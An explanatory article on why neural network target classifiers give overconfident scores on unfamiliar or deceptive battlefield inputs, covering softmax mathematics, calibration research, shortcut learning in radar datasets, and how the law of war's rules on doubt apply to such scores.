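# Overconfident neural network outputs on unfamiliar and deceptive battlefield inputs

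## Confidence scores and the legal rule on doubt

A neural network classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, infrared images or radar returns, into a fixed list of classes. With each answer it gives a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1. Armed forces want such programs to search sensor data for targets much faster than people can. But the confidence score can be very high for an object unlike anything in the program's training, or for one that an enemy built to fool it.

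Suppose engineers train a classifier on images of tanks, trucks and howitzers. A drone running the classifier films a combine harvester on farmland, and the output is "tank, 0.98". Nothing has malfunctioned, but a soldier could easily take the number for a 98 percent chance that there is a tank in the field. The law of war has rules for attackers who are in doubt about whether a target is civilian. Whether a number like 0.98 can settle that doubt depends a good deal on where the number comes from.

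### How the program arrives at 0.98

The network is trained on images that people have labelled "tank", "truck" or "howitzer". The range of objects, places, sensors and conditions covered by those images is the training distribution. The network is a long chain of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers gradually until the labelled class gets the highest score for nearly all the images.

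Given a new image, the network first computes one raw score per class, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax formula then turns the raw scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score and divides each result by the total. With K classes and raw scores z₁ to z_K, the share of class i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)]

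The program picks the class with the largest share, and that share is the confidence score. Raw scores like these would produce the harvester's 0.98:

| Class | Raw score | exp(raw score) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 6.0 | 403.43 | 0.9787 |
| Truck | 1.8 | 6.05 | 0.0147 |
| Howitzer | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.0066 |

The shares always sum to 1, even when the camera is pointing at a harvester, a cow or a covered lens. With three classes (tank, truck and howitzer), the highest share can never be less than a third. The program cannot answer "none of these" because it has no such class. Engineers can add one, but then they have to supply training images for it, which means guessing what the drone will fly over. Some networks instead score each class separately, so all the scores can be low at once. This makes it possible to reject the harvester, though it can still score high on "tank".

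Softmax also discards the overall level of the raw scores, because only the differences between them affect the result. Subtracting 6 from every raw score in the table gives 0, −4.2 and −5, but the confidence score is still 0.98. A harvester can therefore be classified as a tank with high confidence without looking much like one, as long as it looks even less like a truck or a howitzer. The exponential also turns modest differences into near-certainty, since a lead of 4.2 over "truck" becomes a ratio of about 67 to 1, and a lead of 7 would become roughly 1,100 to 1. Researchers have proved that, for one widely used family of networks, the score tends to 1 as inputs move ever further from the training data.

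The score has no effect until someone attaches an action to it, usually by setting a threshold, say 0.95, above which the software draws a box on an operator's screen, sends an alert or, in an autonomous weapon, starts an attack. Lowering the threshold catches more real tanks but also lets through more false detections, and raising it reduces both. A threshold of 0.99 would exclude this harvester but not another that scored 0.995.

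The amount of this technology in weapons has changed over time. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), guardian of the law of war, describes a survey that found 49 weapon systems able to select and attack targets on their own, and another 50 that used automatic target recognition only to advise a human. The autonomous systems generally used simple hand-written rules to recognise targets such as missiles and radars, and people supervised almost all of them. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) warns of looser limits on where and against what militaries use such weapons, and of artificial intelligence entering the targeting process.

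### Calibration and overconfidence

A user can read a score of 0.98 as a probability only if about 98 in every 100 answers with that score are correct. Calibration is this agreement between scores and the rate of correct answers, and overconfidence is a score higher than that rate. Both depend on the inputs used to measure them, which people tend to forget once they have a good result.

Suppose the engineers in the invented case collect 1,000 answers of "tank, 0.98" on test images of tanks, trucks and howitzers, and 980 are right. The score is perfectly calibrated on that set. The drone is then used at harvest time, when 300 of every 1,000 such answers come from images of harvesters. Those 300 are all wrong, and 98 percent of the other 700 are right, which gives 686 correct answers, or about 69 percent. Accuracy fell because the mixture of objects in front of the camera changed, while the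 network and the score stayed the same.

Even a well-calibrated confidence score describes only a group of answers. Of the answers scored at 98 percent, one in fifty is still wrong, and the score doesn't help identify which. The ICRC's 2019 report distinguishes reliability, or how often a system fails, from predictability, or how it will perform in a particular circumstance. Calibration concerns reliability, but the soldier looking at the harvester needs to know about that particular object in that field.

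Error rates from tests have a similar weakness. In *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Lieber Institute, 2025), Charles Trumbull, a law professor and former US State Department lawyer, imagines a loitering drone that recognises armoured vehicles 99 percent of the time in tests but also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. How often its "armoured vehicle" identifications are correct depends on how many of each vehicle it meets. If it meets 100 armoured vehicles and 10 buses, it makes 99 correct identifications and one false one. If it meets 10 armoured vehicles and 100 buses, it makes about ten of each, so about half are wrong even though the error rates are the same.

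Trumbull proposes flying the drone at night, when the buses are empty and parked, and keeping it at least 500 feet from schools. These are sensible measures that change what the network encounters and how much harm a mistake would do, without changing the network itself. But they depend on someone having tested the weapon on buses, because planners have no one-in-ten figure for an object that nobody thought to test.

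### Unfamiliar objects, changed conditions and deception

High scores can go wrong in war for quite different reasons, and the remedies differ accordingly.

The object may be unfamiliar to the classifier. A harvester fits no class on the list, so every label the classifier can give it is wrong, and a sharper picture would not help. A newly fielded tank is a milder case because a correct label exists, but no training image showed a tank of that shape.

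A familiar object may also appear in changed conditions. For example, the training images may show tanks from the side in summer daylight, while the drone films one from above, in falling snow and through a scratched lens. "Tank" is still on the network's list of labels, but the image no longer resembles the training images with that label. Better sensors or more varied training images can help. Engineers call both new objects and changed conditions unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, inputs because they lie outside the training distribution.

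An opponent may deceive a classifier by putting out decoys that look like military targets, or by disguising a missile launcher as a civilian lorry. It may also use an adversarial input, which somebody has altered by computation so that the classifier gets it wrong or fails to detect it. Unfamiliar inputs such as harvesters and snow cause failures by chance, but an enemy looks for inputs that fail and repeats them. A test error rate of 1 percent therefore does not limit how often a trick will work once the enemy has found it. A good decoy closely resembles the training images, as its makers intended, so a method that flags strange-looking inputs may well pass it.

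People also misidentify vehicles, but the ICRC argued in 2019 that image-recognition networks make mistakes no human would because they have no understanding of meaning or context. A person watching the harvester would also notice the half-cut wheat and the trailer beside it.

### What the treaty requires

The main written rules on what an attacker may target are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives. Three other provisions bear on doubt, and people often misjudge how broadly each one applies.

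Under Article 50(1), an attacker who is unsure whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one. The doubt concerns status, meaning whether someone belongs to the armed forces or to another group the article excludes from the definition of a civilian. A civilian can also lose protection while taking a direct part in hostilities, but that rule is in Article 51(3), which has no doubt clause. In the invented case, Article 50(1) would protect the harvester's driver if his status were in doubt, but the classifier has no class for him.

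Article 52(3) covers only objects "normally dedicated to civilian purposes". The treaty's examples are a place of worship, a house or other dwelling, and a school. If an attacker doubts whether such an object is making "an effective contribution to military action", the attacker must presume that it is not. The phrase "normally dedicated to civilian purposes" also appears in the 2003 trial judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, in a passage reproduced by the Case Matrix Network, a legal research service.

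Article 52(3) seems to assume that the attacker already knows an object's ordinary purpose, so its wording does not fit the harvester neatly. An attacker who knows that the machine is a harvester, but suspects that it is carrying ammunition, must presume that it is not. If the attacker cannot tell whether the machine is a harvester or a tank, the doubt is about what the object is. Trumbull's Lieber Institute article describes the rule more broadly, as a bar on attacks where there is doubt about an object's legal status. That may be a sensible reading of the treaty as a whole, but it goes beyond the text of Article 52(3). Even on the narrow reading, the harvester still has protection, because Article 52(1) forbids attacks on civilian objects and attackers have a separate duty to check their targets.

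That duty is in Article 57(2)(a)(i). People who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the targets are not civilians or civilian objects, that they have no special protection, that they are military objectives as Article 52(2) defines them, and that the Protocol does not otherwise prohibit attacking them. The duty is limited to what is feasible, but it covers every target, including tanks, whether or not anyone has doubts. It falls on people, so a program cannot fulfil it for them, although they may use one to help.

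Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A list of vehicle types can capture an object's nature reasonably well but hardly captures its use. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying only civilians before the strike. The output "bus, 0.98" would be correct throughout, even though the bus would be a lawful target only part of the time. The "truck" class in the invented case has the same problem.

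None of these provisions sets a numerical threshold for doubt. They also do not bind every state as treaty law. *Sources, scope and application of the law on legitimate targets* lists Iran, Israel, Pakistan, Somalia, Turkey and the United States among the states that are not party to the Protocol. The basic duty to distinguish still binds these states, because it is customary law, but lawyers disagree about how far the doubt clauses also bind them as customary law.

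### The score-threshold rule

A score-threshold rule treats a confidence score above a set value as showing that there is no doubt about a target's status. If the value were 0.95, an output of "tank, 0.98" would end the inquiry, and the presumptions in Articles 50(1) and 52(3) would not apply.

A rule that uses a score threshold to settle legal doubt goes further than the ordinary threshold for showing a box on a screen. The display threshold only brings an object to somebody's attention, and the legal judgement still has to be made. But if operators have a few seconds per box and never reject one, the threshold that engineers chose for display works in practice as a rule about doubt, even though nobody decided that it should.

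No treaty contains a score-threshold rule, so adopting one would be a design or policy choice. A software team could program the system to stop requesting a second look when the score is above 0.95. A commander could let operators count such a score as positive identification under the rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use force. Article 36 of the Protocol obliges states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances, and reviewers might approve a system on condition that it engages only above a certain score. The choice would be hardest for outsiders to see in the software, where it may be a single line in a settings file.

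Negotiations on new rules have so far not moved toward a confidence threshold or a clause on doubt. A group of governmental experts (GGE) is working on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that had the experts' provisional consensus that December, contains neither provision. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", legal reviews, testing that includes realistic simulations, and safeguards by states against automation bias, the tendency of people to defer to a machine's answer. According to the ICRC, the July 2026 draft also required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable, but dropped an earlier rule that limited these weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature.

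In November 2026 the convention's member states agreed to spend two years developing an instrument, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported. They left the experts to recommend its legal form and did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

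## Why a network can be certain about inputs unlike anything it was trained on

A score-threshold rule makes sense only if the confidence score drops when the input is unfamiliar. For one large family of networks, mathematicians have proved that the score instead rises towards 1 as the input moves far from the training data in almost any direction. Many people expect it to drop, since a person who had never seen a combine harvester would probably hesitate over one. The proof does not cover ordinary photographs or some newer networks. Those networks can still give high scores to unfamiliar objects, but for other reasons, which have more to do with what a network learns from its training images.

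### The proof for ReLU networks

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved the result in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) for networks built from simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive or zero otherwise. This last step is called a ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. The proof still holds when the network includes the other usual parts of an image network, such as convolutions, pooling and skip connections.

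For a given image, every unit is either on (passing something forward) or off. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, so each raw score is a linear function of the pixel values plus a constant. If the image changes enough, some unit switches and a different linear formula applies. An image can be treated as a point in a space with one coordinate per pixel value. The network is called "piecewise linear" because it divides this space into flat-sided regions, each with its own formula. The number of regions may be enormous, but it is finite because a finite number of units has only finitely many on-off patterns.

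A ray that starts at the origin, the all-black image where every pixel value is zero, and extends through any other image eventually enters a region it never leaves. The regions are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it, so the ray cannot return to a region it has left. Because there are finitely many regions, the ray can only change regions finitely many times.

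In that last region the formula is z = Vx + a, where x is the input, V is a matrix with one row per class and a is a list of constants. Along the ray each raw score therefore changes at a steady rate, which depends on the class's row and the direction of travel. The class with the highest rate pulls ahead of all the others, and its lead grows without limit. If t is the distance from the origin, gⱼ the rate at which the lead over class j grows and cⱼ a constant, the softmax formula gives the leading class a confidence of

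p = 1 / [1 + Σ exp(−gⱼt − cⱼ)]

where the sum runs over all the other classes. Every gⱼ is positive, so every exponential shrinks to zero as t grows, and p tends to 1.

This result requires that no two rows of V be identical in any region. If the rows for "tank" and "truck" were identical, the two scores would rise at the same rate and the gap between them would never grow. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine this happening in a normally trained network, and if it did, it would invalidate the result only for points in that region. The result holds for "almost any direction" rather than every direction because two different rows can happen to give exactly the same rate along a particular ray. Such directions make up a vanishingly small share of the total.

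The argument applies regardless of what the input shows. Far from the training images, the network chooses the class whose score has the steepest slope, and training included no images from that region to set the slope.

Suppose that in the last region the invented classifier's raw scores grow per unit of distance by 0.9 for "tank", 0.5 for "truck" and 0.2 for "howitzer", and that the constants are zero.

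| Distance | Tank score | Truck score | Howitzer score | Confidence in "tank" | Same, scores divided by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 0.981 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 18 | 10 | 4 | 0.9997 | 0.981 |
| 40 | 36 | 20 | 8 | above 0.9999 | 0.9997 |

The network is close to guessing at distance 1 and almost certain at distance 20, even though the input has only moved further from the training data.

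### Why temperature scaling does not help

The last column of the table shows the effect of temperature scaling, the most common repair. Engineers divide all the raw scores by a fixed number, the temperature, before applying softmax. They choose the temperature that best calibrates the scores on a set of test images. A temperature of 2 halves every lead, so the confidence of 0.981 appears at distance 20 instead of 10. A temperature of 100 would move it to distance 1,000, but raw scores that used to give a real tank a confidence of 0.98 would then give only 0.34, barely above the minimum for three classes.

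Rejecting low-scoring inputs does not help here either, because these inputs score high. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024), which also studies ReLU classifiers, proves that training several networks and measuring how far they disagree does not solve the problem. Under its assumptions, the common measures of uncertainty, including those based on several networks, settle at fixed values as the input becomes extreme and so stop responding to how strange it is.

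Temperature scaling also fails on inputs much closer to the training data. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested it on large pretrained networks for satellite images and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy when simulated cloud covered the images. For one group of networks, the gap was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it. The engineers had chosen the temperature using clear images, so it did not account for cloud.

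### What happened in the 2018 tests

The experiments by Hein and colleagues are old but still a useful check on the theory. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. On CIFAR-10 test images, the network's mean top confidence was 0.949 and about 91 percent of its answers were correct, so it was slightly overconfident even on familiar images. On photographs of house numbers, for which every available answer was wrong, its mean top confidence was still 0.800. A confidence threshold low enough to accept 95 percent of the CIFAR-10 test images also accepted 78 percent of the house numbers.

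They then gave the network smoothed random noise, and its mean confidence was 0.825. When they searched for small changes to the noise that would raise the confidence, the mean rose to 1.000, though the altered images still looked like noise. High confidence on unaltered noise was common but not universal, and a network trained on handwritten digits averaged only 0.463. All of these networks were trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to reduce overconfidence.

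The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded, usually between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Moving out along a ray multiplies every pixel value by the same factor, so if a picture's brightest pixel is at 0.5, its pixel values can only double before the picture leaves the permitted range. The ray may not reach its last region before then. Radar returns vary in strength far more than pixel values do, but receivers saturate, and engineers usually rescale the data before the network gets them. The theorem therefore does not prove that a classifier will fail on a photograph of a harvester. *Exactness at Inference* (2026), which restates the result alongside a related one, warns that people often overstate the scope of this kind of mathematics.

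Hein and colleagues tested how much the limit matters in practice. They multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the network reached 99.9 percent confidence. This always worked, and for the CIFAR-10 network the median factor was 8.1. They then forced the pixel values back into the permitted range, and 99.9 percent of the resulting pictures still scored above 0.95. At a factor of 8.1 about seven in eight values exceed the maximum, so what remains is a mostly white frame with coloured specks in it. A damaged or overexposed camera might conceivably produce something like that, but it is a long way from a farm vehicle in a field. (The same authors proposed training on noise to lower such scores, a remedy that belongs with the detection methods discussed later.)

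### Training that keeps widening the lead

A harvester photographed on a clear day falls inside the image range, so the explanation for the network's certainty has to apply there. Part of the explanation is the cross-entropy loss, which training tries to reduce. For each training image, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the network's confidence in the labelled class. A confidence of 0.98 gives a loss of 0.020 and one of 0.999 gives 0.001, but the loss stays above zero for any finite lead of the labelled class's score over the others.

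Suppose a network already classifies every training image correctly. Doubling all its raw scores changes none of its answers and lowers the total loss once the correct classes' scores lead the others by a large margin. Doubling them again lowers it further. *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* (2026), crediting a 2018 proof by Soudry and colleagues, states that when the classes are perfectly separable, the loss has no finite minimum and gradient descent, the standard step-by-step method of adjusting the weights, drives the size of the scores towards infinity.

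The harvester's raw scores grow along with those of other inputs. In the invented case they were 6.0, 1.8 and 1.0, and doubling them would raise the confidence from 0.98 to 0.9997. No training image showed a harvester, so the loss never penalized high confidence on one.

Real training stops at some point, which limits the effect. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) studies a much simpler classifier, with noisy labels and more adjustable numbers than training examples. It proves that stopping early gives calibrated scores, and warns that fitting the noisy data perfectly risks poor calibration. The guarantee covers only new examples from the same source as the training data, so it would not apply to the harvest.

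Networks trained with current methods can be less overconfident on altered images than older networks. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older image networks with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) on the large photograph collection ImageNet and on 97 altered versions of it. On familiar images the newer networks were underconfident, meaning their confidence scores were lower than their actual accuracy. As blur, noise and other corruptions got worse, the older networks went from overconfident to extremely overconfident. The newer ones became roughly calibrated or slightly overconfident, and ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even under severe changes.

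This is real progress, and results from 2018 cannot be assumed to hold for today's networks. Recalibration worked very well on familiar images, cutting ConvNeXt's average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.094 to 0.016, but it widened EVA's gap under the two most severe levels of corruption. This is probably because correcting underconfidence raises the scores, which removes the margin that had protected them. The pattern also failed to carry over to four sets of medical images, where convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers regardless of generation. A military user with a few thousand infrared images is arguably closer to the medical case than to ImageNet.

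Those tests also used only objects that the networks had labels for. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) finds that standard models still produce a long tail of overconfident predictions on images that are clearly outside the training distribution.

### Learning the field instead of the tank

A network learns to classify images by whatever distinguishes the classes in its training data, which may not be the object itself. If most of the tanks are on grass and most of the trucks are on roads, the network learns to treat grass as evidence of a tank. Researchers call this a shortcut. Ordinary testing tends to miss it because the test images usually come from the same collection and also show most tanks on grass.

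The best-documented military example is MSTAR, a set of radar images of vehicles that two American defence research bodies, AFRL and DARPA, released in the late 1990s. Researchers have used it since then to test vehicle-recognition programs. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) collects earlier findings about its backgrounds. One team trained a network on clutter alone, the radar echo from the ground around the vehicle, and it named the vehicle correctly more than 40 percent of the time, compared with about 10 percent for guessing among the usual ten types. When another team removed the clutter from the images, a trained classifier's accuracy fell from 98 percent to 33 percent, almost as low as the 27 percent it scored when the team hid the vehicle itself.

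That last comparison probably overstates the problem. A vehicle on a blank background is also an unfamiliar input, which may explain some of the drop. Replacing the background with clutter from elsewhere is a fairer test, and accuracy then fell to between 50 and 60 percent. The vehicle alone can be enough for high accuracy, since a study that used only the vehicle's own echo reported 97.2 percent. The networks could therefore have learned to recognize the vehicle itself, but they learned to rely partly on the backgrounds because that was easier.

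*Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) explains why this went unnoticed for so long. The training and test images had matching clutter, so a network that had overfitted to it lost almost no accuracy on the standard test. Nearly all of this evidence comes from one old dataset, most of it from small networks trained only once. It also concerns accuracy rather than confidence. But if the background adds to the raw score for "tank", then anything on that background gets a higher "tank" score, whatever it is.

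Networks can also use texture and small parts of objects as shortcuts. In an influential 2019 study, Geirhos and colleagues tested convolutional networks and people on hybrid pictures, which had the outline of one object and the surface of another, and found that the networks went by texture while people went by shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) questioned that method in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* and instead removed one kind of information at a time. When they smoothed away texture, ResNet-50, an older network, kept 80 percent of its accuracy. When they cut the pictures into a grid of 36 squares and shuffled them, it kept only 28 percent, while human volunteers kept 76 percent. The network evidently depended on small stretches of outline, which shuffling cuts up. With a newer training recipe, the same network kept 62 percent of its accuracy on the shuffled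 pictures.

Networks for overhead images behaved differently. On five collections of aerial and satellite photographs, Burgert and colleagues found that the networks depended strongly on texture and markedly on colour. This may be harmless in a program that sorts land into fields and housing, because a field can largely be recognised by its texture. The collections contained scenes of that kind, so the result may not hold for programs that pick out vehicles. Still, many military images are taken from above, so there is reason to check.

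### New objects with familiar features

A network can also be confidently wrong when its output depends only on the object. A classifier turns the image into a list of numbers, called features, and calculates the raw scores from them. Training shapes these features to separate the known classes from one another, but nothing in training requires them to preserve information that would distinguish those classes from anything else.

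*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network trained only to tell cars from trucks. It may confidently label a dog "truck" if the dog shares some of the features that distinguish trucks from cars. Dogs and trucks look very different, but the network never needed to learn that to tell cars from trucks. In the harvester's case, perhaps the features that best separated tanks from trucks and howitzers were a heavy body and a long protruding tube. A combine harvester also has a heavy body, and the pipe through which it unloads grain resembles the tube.

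Li and colleagues trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. The dogs' features largely overlapped with the cats' features, and a standard method that measures distance between features did barely better than chance at telling dogs from cats. In a larger test, they used 14 networks trained on ImageNet, both convolutional networks and transformers, and set thresholds that accepted 95 percent of familiar images. On average, more than 60 percent of unfamiliar images also passed, whether the threshold applied to the confidence score or to similar measures.

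Low scores were also a poor guide to whether an input was unfamiliar. Some ordinary ImageNet pictures contain several objects, so no single class scored clearly above the others, and these familiar pictures often got scores as low as unfamiliar ones did. Li and colleagues argue that how clearly one class beats the rest is a separate question from whether the object belongs to any of the classes the network was trained on.

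More data and larger networks help, but slowly. Li and colleagues measured the best result that any method could get from a network's features by training a separate program on both familiar and unfamiliar examples, which nobody can do in the field. Even with features from the largest network they tried, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on images from across the internet, the program fell more than 5 percentage points short of perfectly separating the two on a difficult set.

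### Networks whose confidence falls with distance

None of this is a necessary property of classifiers. A radial basis function (RBF) network scores an input by its closeness to stored training examples. With training examples x₁ to x_N, the raw score of class k is

fₖ(x) = Σ αₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

where the sum runs over the training examples, ‖x − xₗ‖ is the distance to example l, and the weights αₖₗ and the constant γ fix how much each example counts and how quickly its influence fades. Far from every example all the exponentials go to zero, so all the raw scores do too, and softmax gives each class the same share. With three classes the confidence falls to a third.

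Hein and colleagues proved that the confidence lies within ε of 1/K, for K classes, once the squared distance to the nearest training example reaches (1/γ) log[A / log(1 + Kε)], where A is the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. With three classes, γ = 1, A = 10 and ε = 0.01, the required distance is about 2.4, and beyond it no class can score above 0.344. By contrast, the score in the ReLU example above was 0.9997 at distance 20.

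One difficulty with models that lose confidence as inputs get farther from the training data is that distance between pixel values is a crude measure of how unfamiliar an input is. A familiar tank shifted a few pixels to the left can be very far from its own training image, so the model would have low confidence in it too. Engineers can measure distance between learned features instead, but then a harvester with the features of a tank is close to the tanks again. Hein and colleagues called a similar guarantee of low confidence far from the training data a very important open problem for neural networks.

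Some networks partly account for how far an input lies from reference points. *Beyond Accuracy* tried this with a Gaussian process as the last stage of its satellite-image networks. Under heavy cloud, the Gaussian process roughly halved overconfidence at similar accuracy, while temperature scaling had not reduced it.

### Transformers and vision-language models

Many newer image networks are transformers, and the 2018 theorem does not apply to them. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) showed in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that the confidence can tend to 1 only if one class's lead grows without limit. Transformers use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean from the numbers passing through a layer and divides the results by their spread. This gives the numbers a fixed overall size however extreme the input,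 so the leads stay bounded. Batch normalisation, common in convolutional networks, does not limit the leads in this way because it rescales with averages from the training data.

*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proved a stronger result for idealised, infinitely wide networks that predict a number instead of a class. A single layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps the trained output within a fixed bound for every possible input, whereas any network without one has training sets for which its output grows without limit. Small real networks behaved consistently with the theory. The guarantee depends on how training proceeds, because no single bound covers every network that fits the data equally well.

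A bounded lead can still be very large. Suppose the last layer receives 768 normalised numbers, a common size in image transformers, which form a vector of length √768, or about 27.7. If the weights for "tank" and "truck" differ by a vector of length 0.26, the lead can reach 7, which over a single rival means a confidence of 0.999. Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that stable predictions need not be correct. When they trained networks on small proteins and tested them on large ones, normalisation clearly improved the predictions, but they were still worse than on small proteins. In the tests by Li and colleagues, transformers gave confident wrong answers to unfamiliar images much as the other networks did.

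Vision-language models, which learn from images together with text, compute confidence scores differently. The best-known is CLIP, trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) describes how CLIP classifies an image. The user supplies a list of class names, and CLIP turns each one into a phrase such as "a photo of a tank" and then into a list of numbers. It also turns the image into a list of numbers and measures how closely the image matches each phrase. These similarities are at most 1, but CLIP multiplies them by about 100 before applying softmax. If the harvester's similarity were 0.27 to "tank", 0.23 to "truck" and 0.22 to "howitzer", CLIP's confidence in "tank" would be about 0.976.

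The shares still sum to 1 over whatever list the user has typed in. The user can add "combine harvester" without collecting any training images, but still has to think of adding it. CLIP also seems to use shapes more like people do. In the shuffling test by Burgert and colleagues, it kept 76 percent of its accuracy, the same as the human volunteers.

Other vision-language models answer in sentences, and researchers ask them to state how confident they are. A stated "95 percent" is text that the model generates, not a softmax share over classes, so the mathematics above does not apply to it. Only testing can show whether it is reliable, and the results so far are mixed. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) tested GPT-4V and two other models on increasingly damaged images and found that their confidence fell more slowly than their accuracy. Refusing to answer impossible questions improved calibration,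 and GPT-4V did this better than the other two. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) found most models systematically overconfident, but OpenAI's o3 was well calibrated on every task in the study, and models trained to reason about images did better than those trained to reason in text. The tasks included mathematics problems with diagrams, which are quite different from drone images of a field.

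*VL-Calibration* (2026) manually reviewed 1,000 answers and sorted the high-confidence errors by cause. Some came from flawed reasoning, but the main source was visual hallucination, in which the model reports details that are not in the image or misreads those that are. With the harvester, the model might justify "tank" by describing a gun barrel where there is only a grain pipe.

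## Vehicles and vessels the classifier has never seen

A military classifier will encounter many objects that were not in its training data, such as combine harvesters. Crews weld cages and sheet metal onto tanks to protect them from drones, and irregular fighters mount machine guns on pickup trucks. Armies also use captured vehicles. Engineers may leave a vehicle off the classifier's list of types because the enemy does not own any, but the enemy may capture and use some a few months later. Even when the type is on the list, correctly identifying a tank as a T-72 does not show whose it is.

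Civilian vehicles are probably the larger gap in the training data. Farm machines, minibuses and goods carriers vary widely by region, and engineers building a tank classifier have little reason to collect pictures of them until it starts mistaking them for tanks.

Camus, Louvigné and colleagues (2024) point out in *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection* that collecting enough labelled images of military vehicles can be very difficult or even impossible. An army knows only part of what its opponent has deployed, and two vehicles of the same type may carry different equipment or have their turrets pointing in different directions.

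### The ten vehicles in MSTAR

Researchers have often worked around the shortage by reusing MSTAR, the public radar images whose backgrounds gave networks a shortcut. The images come from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), in which an aircraft sends out pulses as it flies and a computer combines the echoes into a picture. SAR works at night and through cloud, but its pictures are grainy and look little like photographs. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (Lee and Kim, 2024) notes that different kinds of vehicle can look very similar in them.

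MSTAR covers two tanks (T-62 and T-72), two armoured personnel carriers (BTR-60 and BTR-70), an infantry fighting vehicle (BMP-2), a scout car (BRDM-2), a self-propelled howitzer (2S1), an anti-aircraft gun (ZSU-23-4), a military truck (ZIL-131) and a bulldozer (D7). All but the bulldozer are Soviet designs. It includes no passenger car, bus, tractor or harvester.

In the standard test, researchers train a network on images taken at an angle of 17 degrees and test it on images taken at 15 degrees. The angles are close and both sets contain the same ten vehicle types, so good networks classify nearly every image correctly. But because the test includes no other types, even a perfect result would be no evidence of how a network handles an eleventh. Lee and Kim, of Pohang University of Science and Technology in South Korea, write that these results do not carry over to real use, where the available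 data are less complete and unknown vehicles are unavoidable.

### Training on seven types and testing on ten

Researchers can test how a classifier handles new types of vehicle without collecting new images. They leave some classes out of training, then run the trained classifier on images of both the held-out classes and the ones it was trained on. None of the classifier's labels is correct for a held-out vehicle, so researchers check whether its confidence scores are lower for those vehicles than for the familiar ones.

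Inkawhich (2023), in *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, ran this test on MSTAR at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. The classifiers had very few labelled images per type, as is likely when a vehicle has only just appeared. Inkawhich first trained a network without labels on about 100,000 radar images from other public collections. About 90 percent of these contained ships, and none contained an MSTAR vehicle. The network learned to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same image and different features for different images.

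Inkawhich then froze the network's weights and trained a small classifier on its features, using 1 to 25 labelled images of each of seven MSTAR types. The other three types were the unfamiliar vehicles. Each run drew the seven types at random, and the published figures are averages over 250 runs.

Each image's score was its highest softmax share at a temperature of 100, which squeezes the shares so close together that only their order matters. The study therefore reports the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar vehicle scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. An AUROC of 100 percent means perfect separation, and 50 percent is no better than chance.

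With one labelled image per type, the familiar vehicle had the higher score in 54.1 percent of pairs, barely better than chance. The figure rose to 70.2 percent with 10 images and 81.7 percent with 25, the most in the study. Even then, the unfamiliar vehicle scored higher in nearly one pair in five. Inkawhich also trained a version on outside examples, the mostly ship images from the first stage, teaching the classifier to give every class equal probability for them. This raised the figure at 25 images to only 84.0 percent.

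The classifiers did reasonably well on the standard test, naming about 90 percent of vehicles correctly when trained on 25 images of each of the ten types. The separation was still improving at 25 images, so a classifier trained on hundreds of images per type would probably do better.

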